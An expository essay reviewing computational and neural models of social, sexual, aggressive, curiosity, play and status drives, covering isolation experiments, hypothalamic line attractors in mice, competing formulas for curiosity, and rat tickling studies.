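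*Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* (Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison with 30 young women and eight-hour sessions. Compared with a normal day, going without food raised hunger by about 33 points out of 100, while isolation raised loneliness by 13. Both made the women more tired and less energetic, by similar amounts. On the normal day, the women were alone in the room but had four meals and four half-hour calls with friends or family. The meals kept them from getting hungrier, but they still got lonelier despite the calls.

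### When isolation goes on

A hungry animal generally keeps looking for food, but a long-isolated animal may attack or avoid others when it meets them. The timing varies widely by species. According to Lee and colleagues, mice become more aggressive after 48 hours alone but not after 24, rats remain friendlier than usual for up to a week, and Siamese fighting fish turn aggressive within 15 minutes. Dulac's experiment is limited as a test of this effect in mice because the researchers chose females to keep aggression out of the results.

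Lee and colleagues propose that long isolation lowers the set point. Suppose a person wants six hours of company a day and gets none. If the drive is the square of the gap between the set point and the actual hours, it is 36, and returning to six hours earns a reward of 36. Suppose instead that after months alone the person's set point has fallen to one hour. The drive is then only 1, and returning to six hours, which is now five hours too many, would raise it to 25, for a reward of −24.

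This ingenious explanation of how the same company can become unpleasant has not been fitted to data. Lee and colleagues do not know whether the change depends on time or on how much failed effort the animal has made. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* counts isolation as short if it lasts less than a week and long if it lasts more than two weeks. It suggests that researchers could instead draw the line for each species at the point where friendly behaviour turns hostile. That definition would be useful, but a theory that used it could not claim to predict when the hostility begins.

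The explanation also predicts too little loneliness. In the example, lowering the set point cuts the drive from 36 to 1, so the person should hardly feel lonely. Yet many people feel lonely for years. During a lockdown in 2020, Stijovic and colleagues asked 87 adults to report their feelings several times a day. On days without any social contact, they felt lonelier but wanted company slightly *less* than on other days. Some of them may have avoided people that day because they did not want company, but loneliness and the desire for company evidently do not always rise together.

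Another explanation is that the set point stays the same but the person's expectations change. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, reward depends on the estimated effect of an outcome, K̂. Someone who expects to be rejected, or to find a party exhausting, may put K̂ near or below zero. They would then stay home even though they still want six hours of company a day. Similarly, Stijovic and colleagues note that lonely people may see their social surroundings as more threatening. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving isolated people several reliably pleasant meetings. If K̂ is too low, they should soon want more, but if the set point has dropped, even pleasant meetings should feel excessive at first.

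Brain studies of lasting loneliness have produced mixed results. *Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness* describes lonelier people as having a stronger response in one reward area when they see someone close to them, even though they are worse at approaching others. In the 2020 scans, lonelier participants had a weaker midbrain response to social pictures. Their response to food was also weaker, so people whose reward systems respond less in general may be more likely to become lonely.

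Long isolation also changes brain chemistry in ways a single set point would not capture. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which two weeks alone increased a signalling molecule, tachykinin, throughout the brains of mice. Blocking one of its receptors in part of the hypothalamus reduced the mice's aggression, while blocking the same receptor in two other regions reduced other effects, such as fear.

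### Models with numbers in them

A few researchers have moved from diagrams to working simulations. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) gives simulated agents a set point of 0.8 for "socialness" and 0.7 for energy, on scales from 0 to 1. An agent's urge to act depends on its deficit and on how much of the relevant resource it perceives nearby. Simulated versions of the hormones cortisol and oxytocin can move the set points as circumstances change. The modellers chose 0.8 as a default rather than measuring it in animals.

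In *A stochastic model for the influence of social distancing on loneliness* (2021), each member of a simulated community has a loneliness score that changes by one rule when they are alone and another when they are talking to someone. The score affects how likely they are to start or end a conversation. Anyone they approach has to accept, which keeps the model simple but leaves out rejection, one of the more likely reasons lonely people withdraw.

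Researchers have also fitted models to the choices of isolated people, but these models do not include a need for company. In *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025) had 40 teenagers aged 16 to 19 spend up to four hours alone, once with their phones and other devices and once without. The teenagers felt less lonely when they could contact people online. After isolation they decided faster to make an effort for rewards, and they learned better which of two slot machines paid out more often. The researchers compared several reinforcement learning models of the slot machine choices, all of which learn from prediction errors. Isolation can change how much a person learns from each error, but no term represents how much company the person has had or wants, so the models leave out how loneliness builds up and what relieves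 it.

Yoshida and colleagues suggest that homeostatic reinforcement learning could include social needs alongside bodily ones. This may now be feasible for mice. Researchers could record the isolation neurons while a mouse is alone, to measure its need independently of how much company it later seeks. They could then check whether this measure predicts how many times the mouse will press a lever to spend ten minutes with a sister. The human experiments still rely on people's own ratings from 0 to 100, and two people who both answer 60 may want very different amounts of company.

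## Sex and aggression: drives that persist without a bodily deficit

Mice seek more company the longer they have gone without it. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that instincts in general build up in a similar way, and in a 1963 book he argued that aggression, too, builds up until the animal releases it. In his hydraulic model, each instinct has a reservoir that steadily fills with fluid, and a spring holds the outlet valve shut. A suitable stimulus, such as a rival, pulls the valve open, and the fluid running out represents the behaviour. The fluid also presses on the valve, so when the reservoir is full, a weak stimulus is enough to open it.

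Lorenz's model predicts that an animal will be easier to provoke after a long time without a fight and harder to provoke just after one. Evidence contradicts the second prediction. According to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, a resident animal is quicker and more likely to attack a second intruder that arrives shortly after the first has gone. A defender of Lorenz could reply that a short encounter excites the animal without emptying the reservoir. That reply works less well for the finding that mice become more aggressive after winning a series of fights, which Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) cite in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*.

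The first prediction has some support, since mice become more aggressive after two days alone. But isolation deprives a mouse of all company, so this doesn't show that a lack of fighting caused the increase.

### No deficit to repair

A homeostatic account would need a bodily quantity that fighting or mating restores, and there is no good candidate. Fighting uses energy and risks injury, and an animal can stay healthy without ever mating. Hormones strongly affect readiness to mate, but mating does not correct a hormone shortage the way drinking corrects a water shortage.

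In male fruit flies, mating drive does depend on the state of the body. Zhang, Rogulja and Crickmore (2016), in *Dopaminergic Circuitry Underlying Mating Drive*, found that the drive falls as repeated matings deplete a male's reproductive capacity. The drive seems to depend on his remaining capacity rather than on a deficit, unlike hunger, which increases with depletion.

Mating is also rewarding while arousal is still increasing. According to *Neural and Hormonal Control of Sexual Behavior*, dopamine release in the male's nucleus accumbens rises as mating progresses and is highest at ejaculation. Keramati and Gutkin's formula defines reward as a fall in drive. If arousal is the drive and this dopamine reflects reward, the formula gives reward the wrong sign for most of the encounter.

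### How a line attractor holds a level

Without a deficit to sustain it, a drive needs some other way to persist. One possibility is brain activity that outlasts whatever set it off. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe the activity of a group of neurons, with time in seconds:

dx/dt = −x/100 + input to x

dy/dt = −y/5 + input to y

Without input, both numbers decay exponentially. The time constant, the time a number takes to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value, is 100 seconds for x and 5 seconds for y. The table shows both numbers when a brief pulse adds 1 to each every 20 seconds.

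| Moment | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the first pulse | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Just before the second pulse | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Just before the third pulse | 1.49 | 0.02 |
| 20 seconds after the third pulse | 2.04 | 0.02 |

The pulses add up in x, while y loses nearly all of each pulse before the next one arrives. On a graph of y against x, the activity drops quickly to the horizontal axis from any starting point and then moves slowly along it. If x did not decay, the activity could rest anywhere on that axis, which would then be a line attractor. With slow decay, it is an approximate line attractor, which can hold a graded value, such as how aggressive an animal is, for a minute or two without further input. The leaky accumulator for hunger works similarly. In a real brain, x and y would each be a pattern of activity across many neurons.

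### Aggression in male mice

David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech studies neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus that carry an oestrogen receptor. Stimulating these neurons makes male mice attack, and silencing them blocks natural aggression. Yet very few of them are active specifically during attacks, so it is hard to see how they control fighting.

Nair and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern across the whole population of neurons. They re-analysed recordings from six male mice that had worn miniature microscopes while meeting intruders. Their model reduces the activity to seven or eight combined quantities and uses linear equations to describe how these change, switching between sets of equations as the encounter develops.

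One quantity had a time constant of over 100 seconds, far longer than the others, and about 20 per cent of the neurons contributed to it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quantity averaged 0.30 while the mice sniffed the intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting (a mild form of aggression) and 0.82 during attacks. Attacks lasted about five seconds each, but the quantity stayed high between them and took tens of seconds to fall after the intruder had gone. A second intruder briefly pushed the activity off the line, but it returned to nearly the same point. That would help explain why an animal is quick to attack a second intruder.

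The time constant also varied between mice. Across 14 animals, these differences accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in time spent attacking.

Nair and colleagues also found a slow quantity in the ventromedial hypothalamus when males mated, though mostly different neurons contributed to it than during fighting. They found none in the medial preoptic area, another part of the hypothalamus, where stimulation makes males mount. Activity there changed quickly and moved through a sequence as the male sniffed, mounted and copulated. Nair and colleagues suggest that the ventromedial hypothalamus represents the strength of a state, while the preoptic area helps select the action.

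### Stimulating five neurons at a time

These recordings could not show whether the ventromedial hypothalamus sustains the activity itself or receives a slowly changing signal from elsewhere. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* by stimulating the neurons directly. The mice had to keep their heads still under a microscope, which made fighting impossible, so they watched other mice fight. In freely moving mice, about 70 per cent of the neurons that contributed to the slow quantity were the same during fighting and watching.

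After removing the fighters, the researchers used patterned laser light to activate five chosen neurons at once, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. In eight mice they chose neurons that contributed to the slow quantity. Activity across the slow group rose with each pulse and only partly decayed before the next, like x in the table, although it stopped building up after the third pulse. In seven mice they stimulated neurons that contributed to a faster quantity, and the response faded between pulses, like y. When they first moved the activity along the line and then stimulated the fast neurons, the activity returned to its new position on the line, not its original one.

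This is good evidence that the region can hold a graded level by itself, but weaker evidence that the level controls aggression, because the stimulation did not visibly change the mice's behaviour. Earlier experiments showed that increasingly strong stimulation of the wider population moves a mouse from sniffing to mounting to attacking. A more direct test would stimulate only the slow neurons in a mouse that is free to fight.

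The slow neurons also excite one another. Vinograd and colleagues stimulated them one at a time and found that one neuron clearly influenced the other in about 36 per cent of the pairs they tested. Mice with stronger influences between these neurons had longer time constants.

A simple equation shows how such connections could produce slow decay. If a group's activity feeds back on itself with strength w, then

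τ · dx/dt = −x + w · x

and the group's time constant is τ/(1 − w). With ordinary fast transmission, τ might be 0.1 seconds, so a time constant of 100 seconds requires w to be exactly 0.999. At 1.000 the activity would never fade, and above that it would grow without limit. If τ is 20 seconds, w needs to be only 0.8, and an error of 0.05 in either direction still gives a time constant between 80 and 133 seconds.

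The simulations of Vinograd and colleagues also matched the data only when they combined fast inhibition with slow transmission of about 20 seconds. Neuropeptides, chemical messengers that typically act more slowly than ordinary transmitters, could provide this slow transmission. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues used gene editing to disrupt the region's receptors for the neuropeptides oxytocin and vasopressin, and found that the line attractor depended on these receptors.

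### Female mating and the hormonal cycle

*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in 15 female mice, based on recordings from neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus that control whether a female accepts a male. The slowest quantity in these neurons' activity had an average time constant of 111 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the next slowest. This quantity rose with contact from the male, peaked just before he ejaculated and then dropped immediately.

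The level in the female stayed high during natural pauses in mating, which averaged 14 seconds. The researchers then created longer pauses, of one to five minutes, by activating neurons that put the male into a defensive state, and the level remained raised for minutes. With a time constant of 111 seconds, only 7 per cent should remain after five minutes, so the male's continued presence may have helped sustain it. Or the true time constant may be longer, since a separate model that treated the male's behaviour as an input estimated it at more than 200 seconds.

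Liu and colleagues also followed four females through their four-to-five-day hormonal cycle. The line attractor disappeared on days when a female was unreceptive, even if a male mounted her. Removing the ovaries abolished it, and hormone injections restored it. The neurons' average response to a mounting attempt hardly differed between receptive and unreceptive days. Hormones therefore seem to change how long the activity lasts, which a modeller could represent by changing a time constant instead of adding a deficit.

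Receptivity also varied in degree. Across 50 mating trials, the level of the slow quantity accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in how long females spent accepting the male.

### Could the analysis create the attractor?

A model fitted to a small sample of neurons can show a line attractor where none exists. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two networks that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, in which each group of neurons passes activity to the next and none sustains its own. They fitted a linear model to 5 per cent of the neurons in each network. Both fits were excellent, and both showed a line attractor.

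Nair and colleagues measure how closely a system resembles a line attractor with a score, log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are its two longest time constants. The system in the table scores 4.3. Qian and colleagues' chain scored above 6, although it had no attractor. A fitted model with only a few variables cannot contain a long chain, so it can reproduce a long memory only if one of those variables decays slowly.

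This criticism is relevant to the mouse recordings because Liu and colleagues recorded an average of 89 neurons per female, and the neurons that contributed to the slow quantity peaked at different times, as neurons in a chain would. A second fitting method also found the line, but it used the same partial recordings.

The stimulation experiments are a better answer because they disturb the activity and show where it goes. In three females, for example, Liu and colleagues briefly silenced neurons in the region, and the activity left the line and returned to a nearby point on it. But a chain can also add up pulses for a limited time. Testing whether pairs of slow neurons excite each other in both directions would help, since influence in a chain runs mostly one way.

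Stimulation is informative only if the fitted model can represent the true mechanism. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, simulated systems with one resting point, a line of them, or two separate ones. The systems' activity can look identical until someone disturbs them. Even with data from disturbances, a linear model merged the two separate resting points into one, while a nonlinear model recovered all three systems. The distinction matters for aggression because a brain with two resting points would switch between calm and aggressive instead of holding levels in between.

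### Mating drive over minutes and days

Harvard's *Researchers Identify Brain Circuitry That Motivates Mating in Mice* describes work Andermann's laboratory published in 2021 on short-term and long-term changes in mating drive. After briefly investigating a female, a male mouse stays more interested in mating for tens of minutes. A single successful mating reduces his interest, which then returns gradually over days, too slowly to be explained by a level that fades in minutes.

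While the male investigates a female, certain hypothalamic neurons release short bursts of dopamine into the medial preoptic area. The bursts raise the level of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule inside the receiving cells, and increase the activity of an enzyme that it controls. These effects accumulate from burst to burst, on the same principle as x in the table, but here the store is a chemical inside cells.

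After a successful mating, the bursts stop. Stimulating the dopamine neurons restored the motivation of sated males, so physical exhaustion can't fully explain their loss of interest. Silencing the same neurons in other males reduced their motivation to mate.

*Slow-Timescale Regulation of Dopamine Release and Mating Drive Over Days*, a 2025 preprint, helps explain how mating drive recovers. The background level of dopamine in the preoptic area fell after mating and took a week to return. At first the dopamine neurons fired less. They also became less able to make and release dopamine, and this ability came back gradually over the week.

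Male rats that have mated to exhaustion take even longer to recover. *Endocannabinoids Interact With the Dopaminergic System to Increase Sexual Motivation* reports that two-thirds of them show no sexual activity with a new receptive female a day later, and that full recovery takes 15 days.

Lorenz's reservoir model fits mating better than fighting, because mating lowers the drive and time restores it. In mice, though, the neurons' capacity to release dopamine seems to be what refills. Meeting a female also increases a male's drive, whereas in Lorenz's model it would only release drive that had already built up.

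### Touch as a trigger

An aroused male also needs a cue for when to mount. In *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025) stimulated neurons in the preoptic area of male mice. The males sang even when alone, but they mounted only when they touched something, whether a female, another male or a ball. They still mounted in the dark, but not when the researchers had numbed their faces.

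To find where the brain combines arousal with touch, the researchers recorded 2,300 neurons in nine brain regions. In one small part of the thalamus, about 40 per cent of the neurons responded more strongly to stimulation and touch together than to either alone, compared with 5 to 15 per cent in the other regions. For most of these thalamic neurons, the combined response was greater than the sum of the two separate responses. Touch excites them, while arousal removes their usual inhibition. The two signals therefore combine more like multiplication than addition, so neither has much effect without the other.

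Salay and colleagues then silenced a genetically defined group of these neurons in seven males. The males sang to females and investigated them as much as usual, but only one mounted. Wanting to mate and starting to mate therefore depend on partly separate circuits. The same neurons also responded less to touching a female just after ejaculation than before.

### Choosing a target and ending the state

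These models explain how a state can persist and vary in strength, but they explain less about why an animal directs it at a particular target. The thalamic neurons respond similarly to touching an anaesthetised female, an anaesthetised male or an object. Salay and colleagues suggest that the selectivity comes from the mating drive, presumably because a female's scent triggers that drive. In the line-attractor equations, the target appears only as an input, and the modeller has to specify which animals provide it.

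The equations also have no mechanism for ending a state quickly. The female's slow activity drops immediately after the male ejaculates, much faster than a time constant of 111 seconds allows, so something must actively suppress it. *Post-ejaculatory inhibition of female sexual drive via heterogeneous neuronal ensembles* identifies a possible source: a group of mostly inhibitory neurons in the female's preoptic area that responds to male ejaculation. Activating these neurons is enough to suppress her sexual motivation. The aggression recordings show no comparable signal that would stop a fight when one mouse gives in.

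It is unclear how much of this applies to people. Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025), in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, suggest that such internal states may contribute to human emotional feelings, but their evidence for line attractors comes from mice. A state that fades within minutes might help explain why someone who has just had an argument snaps at the next person they meet. It could not by itself explain a grudge that lasts for years, which also depends on remembering who caused the offence and still believing it was unfair.

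## Curiosity, play and status: drives without a known deficit

Curiosity, play and the pursuit of status, like mating and fighting, repair no known bodily deficit. Curiosity is the best understood of the three. Researchers have developed several formulas for it, fitted them to people's choices, and found brain circuits that control part of it. For play, they have found circuits but have hardly any equations, and for status, they do not agree on what to measure.

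### Four formulas for curiosity

If the only reward in a maze is at the exit, a reinforcement learning agent that moves at random may never find it, and so never learn anything. Programmers often deal with this by adding an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself as it explores. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, compare three kinds, and Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, test a fourth. In simplified form they are:

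- Novelty: how rarely the agent has met something before. If a picture makes up a share f of everything the agent has seen, its novelty is −log₂ f.
- Prediction error, or surprise: how unexpected an observation is. If the agent gave it a probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p. (This is an error about what will happen, whereas a reward prediction error is about how good it will be.)
- Information gain: how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Ruling out half of a set of equally likely explanations is a gain of 1 bit.
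- Learning progress: how much the agent's performance has recently improved, for example its accuracy in the latest trials minus its accuracy in the trials before.

Novelty and surprise can come apart. A room that someone has never entered, but knew was behind the door, is novel without being surprising.

Suppose an agent has watched three television sets equally often, and each shows another picture when the agent presses a button. The mastered set repeats four pictures in an order the agent knows. The learnable set also repeats four pictures, but the agent is still working out the order. It has narrowed the next picture down to two, and seeing either one would rule out half of the orders it still considers possible. Its accuracy at predicting the next picture has risen from 25 to 50 per cent. The noisy set picks one of 64 pictures at random, and the agent knows this.

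| Reward for the next picture | Mastered set | Learnable set | Noisy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Surprise | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that sought surprise would watch the noisy set forever. An agent that sought novelty would leave it now and then, because the pictures on the other sets become rarer while it isn't watching them. Once all 72 pictures were equally rare, it would spend 64/72, or 89 per cent, of its time on noise. Machine-learning researchers call this attraction to noise the noisy television problem. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* gives a more natural example, in which a child who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck on the pattern of raindrops.

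Information gain and learning progress avoid the trap. An agent that did not yet know the noisy set was random would gain some information from watching it, but less and less over time. Active inference, the theory that organisms act to keep their surprise low, can also include a drive for expected information gain, which *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes as a standard way to formalise curiosity. But information gain is hard to calculate, and Ten and colleagues object that the best exploration strategies under such theories are usually too complex to compute in real situations.

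Learning progress is much easier to compute, but it is unreliable over short periods. Ten and colleagues measure it over a person's last 15 guesses at a task by comparing the earlier guesses with the later ones. For someone guessing coin tosses, luck alone would typically change the score by about 26 percentage points.

Researchers also disagree about whether getting worse at a task should count as learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for counting a drop in accuracy the same as a gain. An agent would then return to a task whose rules had changed, because its accuracy there would fall. However, good and bad luck would no longer cancel out. Measured over 15 guesses, a coin toss would keep earning about 20 points of "progress" on average, so the agent would need a longer record to avoid being drawn to noise.

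### Which formula fits people?

Ten and colleagues tested 382 people with an online game. On each turn, the player chose one of four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods a member of that family liked. In three families, the monsters' appearance determined which food they liked, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the food was random. After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, players could divide 250 turns freely among the families.

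The researchers asked 196 of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them to expect a test. These players spent 37 per cent of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. The other 186 players, without these instructions, spent 23 per cent of their turns on the random family and favoured the easiest one. Noise can therefore hold people's attention too, and in this study it did so more when they were trying hard to learn.

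The researchers then modelled how attractive each family was to a player:

U = w₁ × recent accuracy + w₂ × learning progress

A player with a negative w₁ prefers tasks that they often get wrong. For more than 70 per cent of players, this formula fitted better than accuracy or learning progress alone, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. About 35 per cent of players who mainly sought low accuracy mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64 per cent of those who mainly followed learning progress. The researchers did not assign players to these strategies, so some of the difference may be because good learners have more progress to follow.

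Modirshanechi and colleagues built an experiment closer to a noisy television. Their 57 participants moved through a maze of 58 pictures by clicking one of three disks under each picture. Six of the pictures formed a path to a goal. At the fourth picture on this path, one disk led to a group of 50 pictures that followed one another at random. Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not that they would almost certainly reach the same one every time.

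People whose goal paid 2 francs kept returning to the random pictures, and their searches got no shorter from round to round. It made sense for them to look for a better goal, but an agent seeking information gain would have stopped exploring the part of the maze with the random pictures. Even some people who had found the 4-franc goal kept exploring that part. They did not seem to be lost, since 30 of the 57 participants could later reconstruct the whole path.

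A model based on novelty-seeking fitted these choices best, followed by one based on seeking information gain. By the fifth round, the novelty model correctly predicted more than 60 per cent of individual clicks, compared with 33 per cent by chance. But it has about 30 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard it as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people think.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the monster game, a family's novelty depended only on how often the player had already chosen it, so Ten and colleagues left novelty out of their main models. In the maze, going to rarely visited places was a natural way to look for a hidden goal. *Novelty is not surprise* also found that novelty best explained how people explored, but it suggests that people might seek uncertainty instead if they were asked to draw an accurate map.

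Experiments that measured both novelty and learning progress found that both affected what people chose to explore. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, report that adults stayed longer with a task while they were learning quickly. When they switched, their choice of the next task depended on how much they expected to learn from it and how new it looked. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), 102 children playing a hiding game also preferred characters that were newer or offered more progress. Human curiosity is therefore probably a mixture of the two, and a modeller who wants to predict behaviour in a new task has to know in advance how much each contributes.

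George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity is a response to a deficit: people feel deprived when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. According to *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, partial knowledge can increase curiosity by raising new questions, while further information gradually satisfies it. The gap therefore fits awkwardly into Keramati and Gutkin's formula, because learning something can move the set point further away.

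*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* found that people were just as curious about an answer when they expected getting it to take more time and effort. Wanting to know something therefore seems separate from deciding whether to find out, much as need is separate from motivation in the model of hunger.

### Novelty-seeking in the brain

Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal mechanisms of novelty seeking*, showed four monkeys familiar patterns on a screen. When a monkey looked at a pattern, another replaced it. Some patterns led to one the monkey had never seen, and others led to another familiar one. The monkeys received the same juice either way, but all four looked sooner at the patterns that led to new ones.

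Many neurons in the zona incerta, a small region below the thalamus, became active just before the monkeys looked at these patterns. Inactivating the region reduced novelty-seeking. Dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, part of the midbrain, responded to unexpected juice as usual, but on average they did not respond to novelty or the prospect of it. A likely source of the signal was an area of the temporal cortex that helps recognise and remember objects, where neurons also predicted novelty.

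These results count against models that add novelty to the same reward signal as food or juice. They fit better with the model of Modirshanechi and colleagues, in which one learning system estimates future novelty, another estimates future money, and the agent combines the two estimates only when it chooses an action.

Dopamine may still have a role in novelty-seeking. *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline* links the loss of novelty-seeking in old age to less active dopamine neurons, and cites scans in which novel things increased activity in the parts of the human midbrain where these neurons are common. Ogasawara and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons only in the substantia nigra, so dopamine neurons elsewhere may respond differently.

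Wanting to see something new and wanting to know what will happen may depend on different brain circuits. Dopamine neurons respond when a monkey can find out early whether a reward is coming, but the zona incerta did not show comparable activity in that task.

Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021), in *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*, found that inhibitory neurons in the zona incerta are essential for a mouse's decision to investigate an object or another mouse. *Seeking motivation and reward* describes the wider circuit, which runs from the prefrontal cortex through the zona incerta to the periaqueductal grey, a region in the midbrain. Activating either connection in this circuit increased more intensive investigation, and silencing either one reduced it, but neither intervention changed less intensive investigation.

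### Is curiosity innate or a result of learning?

Learning from errors does not give a system a reason to seek out more of them, just as a student can learn from mistakes without enjoying them. Something else has to make novelty or progress worth pursuing.

An essay in Asterisk traces these drives to innate circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and argues that evolution made exploration and play rewarding because they teach skills that matter later. Alternatively, curiosity may begin as a means to an end. An animal that often finds food by looking around may learn to look around even when there is no food to find.

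The monkey experiments suggest a way to combine these views. Recognising that an object is new requires a memory of other objects, which the temporal cortex can supply. The zona incerta, which lies close to the hypothalamus, then helps turn this information into action. The learning system may therefore detect novelty, while innate circuits make it attractive.

The evidence does not show that the attraction is innate, however, because the monkeys could have learned earlier in life that new things are often useful. A better test would be to raise young animals where new objects never led to anything good, then check whether they still sought them out.

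Curiosity may be innate, but it does not follow from the need to keep the body stable. Yoshida and colleagues add a curiosity bonus to homeostatic reward, which can help an agent find food and water. Like the bonus for palatable food, this bonus removes the guarantee that seeking reward protects the body. If it is large enough, an agent could keep watching a noisy television until it starves.

### Play in rats

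Play behaves more like a need that builds up. *Social deprivation and play in rats* (1980) reports that young rats play-fought much more after a period of isolation. Loneliness could explain this increase, but in a later experiment, play increased equally in young rats that lost only full bodily contact and in those that were more completely isolated. The rats had evidently missed bodily contact, but that could mean either play or touch.

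A modeller could describe the rebound with equations like those for sleep pressure, but would also need a measure of the need to play that does not depend on how much the animal plays, just as slow-wave activity provides a measure of the need for sleep.

Tickling has made it easier to study play in the brain. Rats will chase a person's hand as a game, and when tickled they make calls at about 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. Researchers treat these calls as a sign of pleasure. In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat*, Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) recorded 85 neurons in the periaqueductal grey of five rats. During belly tickling, 48 neurons fired more and 22 fired less.

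Neurons that responded strongly to both tickling and hand-chasing were concentrated in columns along the sides of the region. Tickling involves a lot of touch and little movement, while chasing involves running and no touch, so these neurons are probably not responding to touch or movement alone. They were also less active when the researchers tickled the rats on a brightly lit raised platform, which makes rats anxious and less playful. Across 15 neurons, the median firing rate fell from 11.1 to 9.2 spikes a second.

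When Gloveli and colleagues silenced the side columns with light, the rats called less during tickling and spent less time playing with other rats. The samples were small, with three rats in the social play test. The experiment shows that play depends on this region, but the region also helps control attack, escape and calling, so the wish to play may start elsewhere.

In *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats*, Hayashi, Tateishi and colleagues (2025) tickled young rats for ten days, but only when a rat stood up against the wall. The rats learned to do this and came to prefer the room where they were tickled. When the researchers silenced neurons with oxytocin receptors in part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, the preference disappeared. The rats would sometimes stand up for a tickle and then resist it. In mice, the same part of the hypothalamus also helps control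 fighting and mating.

The training also suggests that curiosity formulas do not explain play. The rats hardly called on the first day of tickling, and called more and more between the fifth and tenth days. If they liked tickling because it was new, or because they were learning from it, their interest should have faded with repetition. Some of the increase was probably because they lost their fear of hands.

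Play also draws on the brain's more general reward systems. *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play* notes that morphine makes rats start playing more often and play for longer, apparently without making them less anxious.

### What play is for

Young animals can spend more than 20 per cent of their time playing, according to *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, so play presumably has some benefit. A traditional explanation is that it lets them practise fighting, hunting and escaping at low risk. Other explanations are that play makes animals more flexible or teaches them how to behave with others.

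*From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* reviews evidence that play improves flexibility. Rats isolated when young were slower to change their behaviour after the rewards for two options were swapped, and an hour of play a day partly prevented this. This is better evidence for the role of play than the effect of isolation alone, but the rats also had company during that hour, which may explain some or all of the benefit.

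*Social play experience in juvenile rats* supports the social explanation, but only for males, which needed early play to develop normal social and sexual behaviour. Evidence that play protects against stress is weaker. In one set of tests, play-deprived rats had normal stress-hormone levels after meeting an aggressive male or unfamiliar rats.

Several of these explanations could be true, but none identifies the signal that makes play rewarding to a young rat while it is playing.

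### The pursuit of status

Many animals compete for rank. In the early 1920s, the Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described how hens settle which of them may peck which, and the phrase "pecking order" comes from this work. But high rank often brings food and mates, so an animal that fights for rank may only want the food and mates.

The evidence that people want status for its own sake is clearer. In 2004, Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler reported that people would give up some money for a better chance of winning a contest if the winner received applause. Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the wider evidence in 2015 and concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive.

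Another view is that this desire is made up of simpler ones. People like attention and approval, dislike humiliation, and want the things that high rank brings. They could learn which positions in their society provide these. According to the Asterisk essay, status is a complex concept that varies with circumstances, and innate circuits cannot represent it in advance, which suggests that learning must be involved. For example, an innate circuit might respond to a stare or a raised voice, but it could not recognise a job title.

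This argument is stronger against an innate concept of status than against an innate drive, since animals can compete for rank without such a concept, as hens seem to. A single drive should also behave differently from several learned ones. If people have one drive for status, a promotion at work should make them care less about their position in the local choir, just as drinking water reduces the desire for other drinks. The promotion may have no such effect if they have several drives.

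Researchers also disagree about what counts as status. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguish dominance, which rests on fear, from prestige, which people freely give to those whose skills they admire. Dominance is easier to measure, because a researcher can turn an animal's wins and losses into a rating like a chess player's, though the animal's brain may keep track of something other than contest outcomes. Hailan Hu's laboratory has found that activating part of the prefrontal cortex makes mice win shoving contests in a narrow tube, but the mice may be trying harder without wanting rank any more than before.

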